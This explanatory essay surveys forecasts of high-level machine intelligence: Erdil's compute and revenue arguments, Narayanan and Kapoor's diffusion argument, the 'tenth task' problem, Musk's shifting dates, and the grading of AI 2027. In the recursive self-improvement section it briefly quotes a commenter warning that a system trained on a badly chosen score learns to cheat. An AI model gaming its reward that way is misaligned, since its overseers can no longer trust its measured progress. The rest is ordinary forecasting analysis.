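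High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task, so it is harder to reach than any single row suggests, and its date depends on the last gap to close. Suppose ten gaps remain and each has an 80% chance of closing by 2030. If they close independently, the chance that all ten will have closed by then is only 11%. If one general advance would close them all together, the chance is 80%. So someone can be impressed by progress on each test and still expect HLMI much later.

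Results from autumn 2026 suggest that many of the gaps close at the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on visual questions and robot tasks, and general language models now rank first and second on Playground, ahead of any system designed specifically for robots. Continual learning may be an exception. If it requires a new training method, models of the present kind could keep improving at everything else and still need a person to tell them what happened last month.

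## Why do some forecasters still expect it to take decades?

Many experts have watched AI's recent gains and still give median forecasts near 2050. The three main arguments for a long wait are that growth in the inputs to AI must slow, that societies take decades to absorb a new technology, and that the last tasks in a job are much harder to automate than the rest. Only some of these arguments are relevant to when machines will be able to outperform people.

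### Growth that has to slow down

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, made the best-known case from inputs in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published in April 2025. Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work, meaning anything an employee could do from home, about 20 years away and gave it a 30% chance within ten. This is a strict version of AGI because he meant "literally everything" done remotely, but it leaves out the physical work that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) include.

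Computing power is the input he and his colleagues worry about most. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize with Erdil, told Patel that training computation had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about a decade. In that time AI learned to play complex games, use language, and reason about subjects such as mathematics and code, which is roughly one big ability for every three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought computation could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power supplies and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would add one more big ability, but he named three that AI might still need: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as a person does.

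Spending on AI can't keep growing tenfold because the economy is finite. If that spending is 1% of world output, two more tenfold increases would bring it to 100%. After that, computing power can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy gets bigger.

Patel objected that new abilities had required little extra computation. Turning a language model into ChatGPT, for example, took only about 1% more. Besiroglu replied that such steps look easy only in hindsight. In 2015 a reasoning model would have seemed impossible, because it depended on training with trillions of words and on many other advances that nobody had yet made. Erdil added that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, had once looked like the main advance still needed, but attempts to extend its methods to mathematics had little success.

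Progress since then has been faster than Besiroglu's count implied. AI's gains in computer use and vision in under two years suggest that the amount of computation needed for a new ability isn't fixed, but the limit on spending remains.

Erdil estimated a date by extrapolating revenue. He estimated that the world's remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year and assumed AI would bring in that much if it did all their work. The chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average pace. But Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since, after adjusting for inflation.

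The date depends heavily on how much growth slows. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year:

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (revenue grows by the same amount each year) | 127 years |

Erdil chose 30%, but wrote that any slowdown would lead to a forecast of several decades. In the table, a 10% fall adds only three years, so his conclusion needs a sharp slowdown. His evidence was the dotcom boom and NVIDIA's revenue, which had grown by roughly the same amount each quarter since early 2023. Two years of one company's revenue can't establish a rate for the next twenty years.

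Erdil also expects AI's cost advantage to shrink as it takes on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but only about a thousand times faster at translation. In 2025 they were less than ten times faster at the sort of research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent did. If this pattern continues, AI will be barely cheaper than people, or even more expensive, when it becomes able to do the last kinds of remote work. Erdil therefore expects it to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. By his figures, matching the computing power of every human brain would take roughly 2,000 times what NVIDIA's data-centre chips could supply in late 2024. The cost argument matters most for HLMI and FAOL, because both are defined partly by cost.

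### What Erdil changed his mind about

On 27 November 2026, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The two agreed on more than Patel expected (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Patel summarises Erdil's estimate as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years.

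| | Erdil in spring 2025 | Erdil in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | About 2045, for all remote work | 2040, for "full automation" |
| Runaway progress from better software alone | About 10% within ten years | 10–20% within three years |
| AI that can play an unfamiliar game from the online shop Steam | "Very far" off | Any game on Steam by 2027 |

Erdil's median has moved by only five years, but Patel's summary does not define "full automation". If the term includes physical work, Erdil's view has changed more than the five-year difference suggests. His dates have always depended on which event he was forecasting. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median in March 2025 for American economic growth above 5% a year was between 2055 and 2060, at least ten years after his date for remote work.

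Erdil's view of the software feedback loop has changed more. His earlier estimate of a 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about 3% over three years, so his new figure is three to six times higher. The comparison is rough because he described the event slightly differently each time. His forecast for games has changed too. He now expects an AI to finish a game it has never seen within about a year, which Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 would be a substantial reason to expect AGI sooner.

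Erdil's 2040 median combines two very different futures. He gives an early explosion a 20% chance. If it would lead to full automation well before 2040, it accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points he gives to full automation by that date. The other 30 points come from the 80% of cases with no early explosion, so the chance of full automation by 2040 in those cases is about 38% (30 out of 80). If 2029 arrives without an explosion, his median should therefore be later than 2040, unless something else has changed his mind by then.

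Even so, Erdil's forecast is no longer late compared with those of surveyed experts. The answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026 implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Erdil sees roughly the same chance that AI will beat every human expert by 2029. The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's study of Anthropic, so its members may have changed their forecasts since.

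### Can AI supply its own inputs?

The best reply to the argument from inputs is that AI can produce some of them, and it already does part of the programming. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

Data may be another such input. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study he funded that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, improved more because of better data than because of better designs. Most of the gains in data came from filtering it more carefully and generating artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in law or medicine, so an AI that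 was good only at machine-learning research could do them too.

Patel concludes that narrow skill at research could lead to general ability. He accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything they do for a living, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The commenter Cindy Wu objects that the hard part is deciding what to measure, because a system trained to raise a badly chosen score will learn to cheat. Patel answers that some good measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

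His evidence on data is useful but covers only pretraining, and companies' private datasets may differ from public ones. The reply is also much weaker for chips. Erdil accepts that AI could eventually speed up the production of chips and power plants, but he thinks it would first have to automate much of the economy. That speedup would come too late to bring full automation much closer. Full automation could come sooner only if research kept accelerating with a nearly fixed stock of chips, which depends on whether *r*, the return on research effort, stays above 1. Erdil adds that some of the most important software improvements work only on very large systems, so developers couldn't discover them without more computing power.

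### Four stages from method to impact

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology improves quickly. They set out this view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but slowly.

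They divide the process into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use those products, and *diffusion* is the wider change in organisations, laws and habits that spreads their use.

Delays can arise at every stage. A method that does well in tests may make a poor product. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

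People may also adopt a product without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Institutions can be even slower to change. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

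### How factories took to electricity

Electricity is their main historical example. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced only the engine with an electric motor, and they gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, with the machines placed to suit the flow of work. Workers also needed different training and more freedom to make decisions, and firms had to experiment to find out what worked.

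The economic historian Paul David found that electricity's benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. For each stage, the table lists dates from curious-abhinav's personal blog, *AI's three stage revolution*, beside coding examples from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in coding |
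|---|---|---|
| Invention | Faraday's dynamo, 1831 | Large language models |
| Innovation | Commercial power stations, 1882 | AI code editors |
| Adoption | A quarter of factories' energy, 1909 | People making simple apps with AI |
| Diffusion | Large effect on productivity, 1920s | Software tailored to each user |

Mowshowitz distinguishes between the time until an AI system has a given ability and the time until it has a given effect on the physical world. Similarly, a forecaster in 1870 would have been right to say that electricity would be able to run a factory in the 1880s but would not transform manufacturing until the 1920s.

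High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are defined by what is feasible, so a forty-year delay in using AI would not change the date of either. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this distinction. They wrote in September 2025 that impacts would be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument. Citing them as evidence that HLMI is decades away because firms change slowly confuses the date when AI becomes capable with the date when it is widely used.

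Their one claim about ability itself is that AI is likely to far surpass people, as it has in chess, at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. In predicting elections, for example, they think trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If so, a machine couldn't be much better than the best forecasters. It could still be slightly better and far cheaper, which is all HLMI requires, so the claim is a stronger argument against superintelligence than against HLMI.

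### Whether AI is spreading faster than electricity did

In software, adoption has taken a year or two, not decades. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that many companies and teams had "basically hit" the point where AI writes almost all their code, which people were still debating a year earlier. By contrast, electricity took 27 years from the opening of the first commercial power stations to supply a quarter of factories' energy. Generative AI also reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% after three years.

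Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count users, and that access to AI costs far less than a personal computer did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after ChatGPT added "thinking" models, less than 1% of its users turned to them on any given day. Narayanan says that coding is now almost completely automated but that the results so far are modest, with teams releasing software somewhat faster and the benefit to users still unclear. In Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme, software firms have adopted AI but have not finished reorganising around it.

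Outside software, people who follow AI closely still see little change. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and says the transformation could take a century. Vinsel (2026) argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are adopting generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable.

This evidence concerns today's AI, and a more capable one might spread differently. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. One plausible reason is that an AI that could do any office job could plan the reorganisation, write the new procedures and train the staff, whereas people had to redesign factories around the electric motor. Parliaments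 would still need time to change laws, and people would need time to trust the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

### When slow adoption does delay ability

Slow adoption would delay HLMI if AI could learn some work only by doing it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a basic point on which Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the AI Futures Project. In the project's scenario, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor think progress comes from repeated exchange between research and practical use.

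Self-driving cars are these forecasters' best example of slow progress. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game did no harm. Cars improved through a similar loop, as better driving allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because developers could expand the driving only as far as safety allowed. Also, much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

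In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) proposes a shortcut in which a company pays enough people to let it record them doing a job, then trains the next model on the recordings. This could work well for tasks that a camera or screen recording captures fully, but it would work less well for decisions that depend on what an employee remembers from a meeting three years ago. If many jobs depend on such knowledge, AI's adoption and ability will have to advance together, and the history of electricity will be relevant to HLMI after all.

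### The tenth task

Even in an office that uses AI for everything it can do, people may still be needed for the tasks it can't. For example, an insurance claims handler might have ten tasks, each taking four hours of a 40-hour week. If AI learns to do nine of them instantly and at almost no cost, somebody must still do the tenth, settling disputes with customers whose cases don't fit the rules, before any batch of claims is finished.

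| What AI does | Human time for one old week's claims | Claims per handler, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 hours | 1 time |
| Five tasks | 20 hours | 2 times |
| Nine tasks, but a person spends 24 minutes checking each | 7.6 hours | 5.3 times |
| Nine tasks | 4 hours | 10 times |
| All ten tasks | None | No human limit |

With nine tasks automated, the firm still needs people to settle claims, but it may need far fewer of them. If the number of claims stays the same, one handler in ten keeps the job, and if it doubles because insurance gets cheaper, two in ten do. Employment would hold steady only if the number of claims grew tenfold.

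Jobs tend to contain more tasks than outsiders think. Erdil told Patel that travel agents spend only a small fraction of their time booking flights and hotels, so automating bookings wouldn't automate the job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the sociologist Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who besides driving also keep food cold, secure loads, inspect and repair the truck, deal with paperwork and talk to customers. Highway driving will probably be automated long before these other tasks.

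In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) applied the argument to programmers in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which people decide what to make, make it, and deliver it to someone who depends on it. AI shrinks the middle step, but they argue that better AI alone won't remove the other two. They take the absence of mass layoffs as evidence, since software has few regulations to slow automation. Discussing the essay on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that the data still don't show AI causing mass unemployment. However, employment figures are a poor test of AI's ability, because firms may hire more programmers when each one produces more, even as AI takes over most of the work.

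In his September note, Narayanan goes further and predicts that even automating 100% of the tasks in most intellectual jobs wouldn't cause a sudden break. In his view, AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential. In the insurer's case, that might be noticing that two separate claims look like the same fraud. On this view, the table's ten tasks leave out part of the job, so automating the tenth wouldn't remove the human limit altogether, although it does in the table.

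The argument fails once AI can do the unwritten work too. According to theahura, the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability, and theahura hasn't heard why any particular human skill, including managing other AIs, should be out of reach. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that today's AI leaves such work to people, but not that future AI must. A firm can also take the tenth task away from people before AI learns it, by redesigning the process so that nobody needs to do it. The insurer could stop negotiating and pay every disputed claim below a certain amount. Factory owners similarly gained most from electricity by changing the factory.

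The last tasks delay a forecast more under some definitions than others. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that can do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation. An AI that did nine of the claims handler's ten tasks well enough would meet that threshold for the job, so the argument gives little reason to expect this kind of AGI to arrive late. It gives a much better reason to expect HLMI and FAOL to arrive late, because one remaining task is enough to prevent either.

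Narayanan and Kapoor add that people will shift to new tasks that AI can't yet do, and that those tasks will become the valuable ones. That could postpone a milestone defined by whatever work has economic value at the time, but not one defined by a fixed list, such as the 2025 roles in the AI safety leaders' survey.

People may choose to keep some of the remaining work. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good, because people need to be involved enough in the process to stay in control of it. Keeping work for that reason would not delay full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns only what machines could do.

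## How accurate have earlier forecasts been, including Musk's?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but in 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had made a more specific forecast in 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

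Early programs had proved theorems in logic and played passable draughts, and Simon expected other abilities to follow at a similar pace. Hubert Dreyfus, who later refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's poll, compared this reasoning to treating the first monkey that climbed a tree as progress towards landing on the moon. Real early progress may not show how much more is needed.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined whether Simon's mistake was typical in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of predictions published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts gave much the same dates as non-experts, and failed predictions looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. These results give little reason to trust experts' dates more than other people's,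 although people who publish a date may not be typical of people who have a view.

Human-level AI has not arrived, so every forecast of it that has failed so far must have been too early. A forecast of 2116, for example, can't be shown to be too late until human-level AI exists. This history therefore doesn't prove that forecasters are always too early.

### Musk's dates

The table turns phrases such as "next year" in Musk's statements into calendar years.

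| When and where | Smarter than any person | Smarter than everyone combined |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020, New York Times | By mid-2025 | – |
| March 2024, X | 2025 | 2029 |
| April 2024, interview with Nicolai Tangen | End of 2025 | 2029 |
| December 2024, X | End of 2025 | Maybe 2027 or 2028 |
| February 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | – | 2029 or 2030 |
| June 2025, Y Combinator event | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" | – |
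| September 2025, All-In Summit | 2026 | 2030 |
| January 2026, Davos | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
| February 2026, interview with Patel | – | 2031 or 2032 |
| June 2026, X | – | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026, The Economist | – | About 2031 |
| August 2026, X | End of 2027, digital work only | – |
| September 2026 | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | – |

Some of the wordings don't fit the columns well. In 2020 Musk said AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, which could mean one human or all of them. In April 2024 he told Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI's total "sentient compute" would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes the full passage in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by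 next year*, paraphrased it as AI being smarter than "every human on earth", which could mean each human separately. The June 2026 entry also relies on a paraphrase, from Dunya News' *AI technology will soon surpass human intelligence, predicts Musk* (2026).

Old forecasts also recirculate as new ones. Sina's *马斯克预测:AI将在5年内超越全人类集体智慧* (2026) appeared on 26 July but covers the Davos talk from January. A month earlier, Sina's *马斯克预测:2027年左右AI智力或将反超人类* (2026) carried a report, apparently from December 2024, that AI would surpass any individual human by the end of 2025, a date already six months in the past.

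Musk has had to postpone the first date repeatedly. In April 2024 he predicted the end of 2025, which was about 20 months away. In January 2026 he said at Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year. On 31 August he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, leaving out work that involves "shaping atoms". His predicted date was then still 16 months away, 28 months after the April 2024 forecast. In September, according to Jin, he included all fields and moved the date to 2028.

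On 22 November 2026, Musk wrote on X that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", in reply to the science communicator Liv Boeree, according to *Welcome to the Singularity*, a post on the Free Republic forum (srmanuel, 2026). He gave no test for this claim. Models were still falling short of Epoch AI's standard for employees that month, so his forecast can't be counted as having come true.

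Musk's second date, for AI exceeding all humans combined, has moved from about 2029 to about 2031. In April 2024 he said it was five years away, and in July 2026 he said it was around five years away. Neither date has passed, so the forecast can't be scored yet. In the December 2024 post he unusually gave a probability, putting the chance that it would happen by 2030 at about 100%. In February 2026 he changed the date to 2031 or 2032, which, if correct, would make the December 2024 forecast badly wrong.

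The slower forecasts could also be wrong. If AI became better than people at everything in 2029, the date Musk gave in April 2024 would have been about four years too early, and the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would have been 18 years too late. According to Morris, Musk had expected full AGI in 2029 until he brought the date forward in 2024, and that older forecast would look more accurate than either.

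### The money and the bet

Musk gains if investors believe the dates he predicts. Morris noted in April 2024 that Musk was trying to raise billions for his AI company, xAI, at a valuation of up to $18 billion. Ingham reported that SpaceX's sale of shares to the public in June 2026 temporarily made Musk the world's first trillionaire. Morris also listed things that Musk had promised too soon: self-driving Teslas, a flight to Mars by 2024, and the Cybertruck, which came out more than two years late.

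Marcus argues that the errors are nearly always in the direction that raises the share price, and that technology reporters seldom ask about this. He sees the August 2026 forecast as the April 2024 forecast with a later date. He offered to bet Musk a million dollars against each forecast and got no reply either time.

The direction of the errors is decent evidence of bias. Musk's silence about the bets is weaker evidence, because a million dollars is too little to matter to someone so rich, whatever he believes. His interest in selling AI also doesn't explain everything he says about it. He has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, which would seem unlikely to help him attract investors.

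Sceptics have also been badly wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee how fast AI would advance in mathematics. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, but it came true within about fifteen months.

### Forecasts that came too late

In the 18 months to October 2026, most people who made numerical forecasts of AI progress underestimated it. Todd compared forecasts from several groups with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025.

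| What was forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
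| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel, so the typical forecast missed by even more on the two benchmarks. Company leaders came closest but were a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If what Musk forecast in April 2024 also took one to three times as long as he expected, AI would become smarter than any one human between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2029. This is only a rough guide, because that ratio comes from much shorter forecasts.

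Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts missed. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains on hard tests. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in four months, it will reach 10% after another year if it keeps gaining two points every four months, but 32% if it keeps doubling.

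He graded several forecasts for December 2026 in October, and he doesn't discuss how grading early affects his scoring. AI can exceed a forecast before the deadline, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the deadline passes, so early grading finds underestimates first. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. However, the mathematics and programming scores beat his forecasts a year or more before the deadline, and early grading can't explain misses that large.

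Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than forecasters had expected, in July 2025. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament in 2022 in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about threats to humanity. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030.

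Physical tasks have taken longer than forecast. The researchers whom Grace and her colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. No robot could, and every language model still failed at laundry in the humanoid test of November 2026. The same researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022. Averaging the early and late misses would hide this difference, which matters a great deal for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because HLMI includes physical tasks such as folding laundry.

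### A crowd that got the benchmarks roughly right

One group did much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI later checked their answers. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
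|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

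The forecasters in the FrontierMath row expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, who answered some months later and was more optimistic about AI than most of his panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026. People who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it seem to have been better at this kind of question than a broader group of experts, at least in a year when AI moved fast. In a slow year, the same optimism would have made their forecasts less accurate.

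Even this group predicted only half the actual revenue. Part of the error came from the survey form, which gave a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion. It actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also greatly overestimated how many Americans would be worried about technology.

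### How AI 2027 has held up

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario is unusual for a story about the future because it includes many figures that readers could check. The AI Futures Project later graded the scenario itself.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had been roughly 65% as fast as forecast. At that pace, developments predicted for ten months after publication would take about 15 months. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

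Those averages cover very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. On SWE-Bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model got 74.5%. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace the forecasters say they intended to predict, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. Counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by category, would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75% or more.

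The scenario reaches superintelligence 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 49 months, until about May 2029. At 90%, it would take 36 months, until the spring of 2028. Lifland and colleagues warned in February that this calculation was probably too optimistic, because computing power and the number of researchers would grow more slowly. By November they worried that it was too pessimistic. Using METR's study of Anthropic, they estimated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario, though in February they had graded it as behind.

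*AI 2027* has been somewhat slow on average after 16 months, which is a good result compared with most of the forecasts in this period. This is much weaker evidence about the part people argue over, what happens once AI does the research, because the scenario doesn't reach that point until 2027.

### Why a good score on benchmarks settles so little

People who disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive often agree about next year's test scores. That fits Epoch AI's finding that forecasters who expected HLMI early were about as accurate as those who expected it late. Suppose one person expects HLMI in 2030 and another in 2050, and both predict a score of 40% on FrontierMath. If the result is 40.7%, both predictions were equally accurate, so the result gives no reason to favour either date.

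Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for instance, disagree mostly about how much benchmarks reveal about real work. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems where a score of 1 matches human experts, an AI scored 1.13 by the end of 2025. But METR's study of Anthropic found that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of AI research. RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once.

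Revenue is closer to real life, but customers will pay for a tool that does only part of a job. A billion people using a moderately helpful assistant could bring in more money than a thousand copies of a machine that meets every condition for HLMI. In *AI 2027*'s first year, revenue ran ahead of the scenario even though its authors judged that software research had sped up less than the scenario predicted. Forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, but someone who expects HLMI in 2028 could have predicted that as easily as someone who expects it in 2060.

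### What would make a better record

The useful questions are those that people who forecast early dates would answer differently from people who forecast late ones. One is whether AI can finish an unfamiliar video game by 2027, as Erdil forecasts. Others would be how many of Epoch's office tasks AI completes to an employee's standard, or how often a robot does the laundry without help.

It is also harder for graders to shift their standards later if they state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this in grading a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four had no verdict after two years, with two still open and two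 too early to grade.

Probabilities matter too, because they make it possible to score a forecast. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For example, an optimist might say every year that there is a 70% chance of AI outperforming everyone by the end of the next year, while a pessimist always says 5%. Both stop forecasting when it happens.

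| The event happens in | Optimist's total | Pessimist's total |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Year 2 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Year 3 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| Year 5 | 2.05 | 0.91 |

If the optimist's first forecast was for the end of 2025, as Musk's was in 2024, 2027 is year 3. If the event happened that year, the two would have almost equal records, with the optimist wrong twice and the pessimist once. Every further year of delay would count against the optimist. Anyone who keeps predicting the event for "next year" will eventually be right if it ever happens, so one correct forecast would prove little about Musk's judgment.

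Musk's figure of about 100% by 2030 is the only one of his forecasts that this method could score cleanly. The deadline is four years away, and by then people will need to agree on how to measure the combined intelligence of eight billion humans.

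## Can human and machine intelligence be added up?

To check Musk's forecast, someone would have to add up the intelligence of eight billion people and compare it with the total for all machines. Weights and wages can be totaled this way, but temperatures can't. Two cups of tea at 50 °C are still at 50 °C when poured into one pot. If intelligence behaves more like temperature than like weight, "less than 1% of all intelligence" has no clear meaning until someone names another quantity to measure instead.

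### What a share requires

*Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the conditions for adding measurements that scientists worked out in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. There must be a way to order things from less to more and to join them so that the measurement of the whole equals the sum of the measurements of the parts. Length meets both conditions, since two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod. Calculating a share of a total also requires the same unit for everything in it and a zero that means "none".

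Without a true zero, a share of a total depends on the choice of scale. Suppose one room is at 20 °C and another is at 10 °C. The warmer room has 67% of the combined figure in Celsius, 58% in Fahrenheit (68 and 50 degrees), and 51% on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero.

IQ has no true zero either. The first IQ formula divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists now fit test scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 instead. An IQ therefore gives only a person's standing relative to a group, as the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*. Eight billion people with an average IQ of 100 have 800 billion IQ points between them, and that total would stay the same if everyone became far more capable and psychologists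 reset the scale.

Two people with an IQ of 100 do not add up to one person with an IQ of 200. Pairs of people with average IQs are common, but on a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of 15 points, only about one person in 77 billion would score 200 or above.

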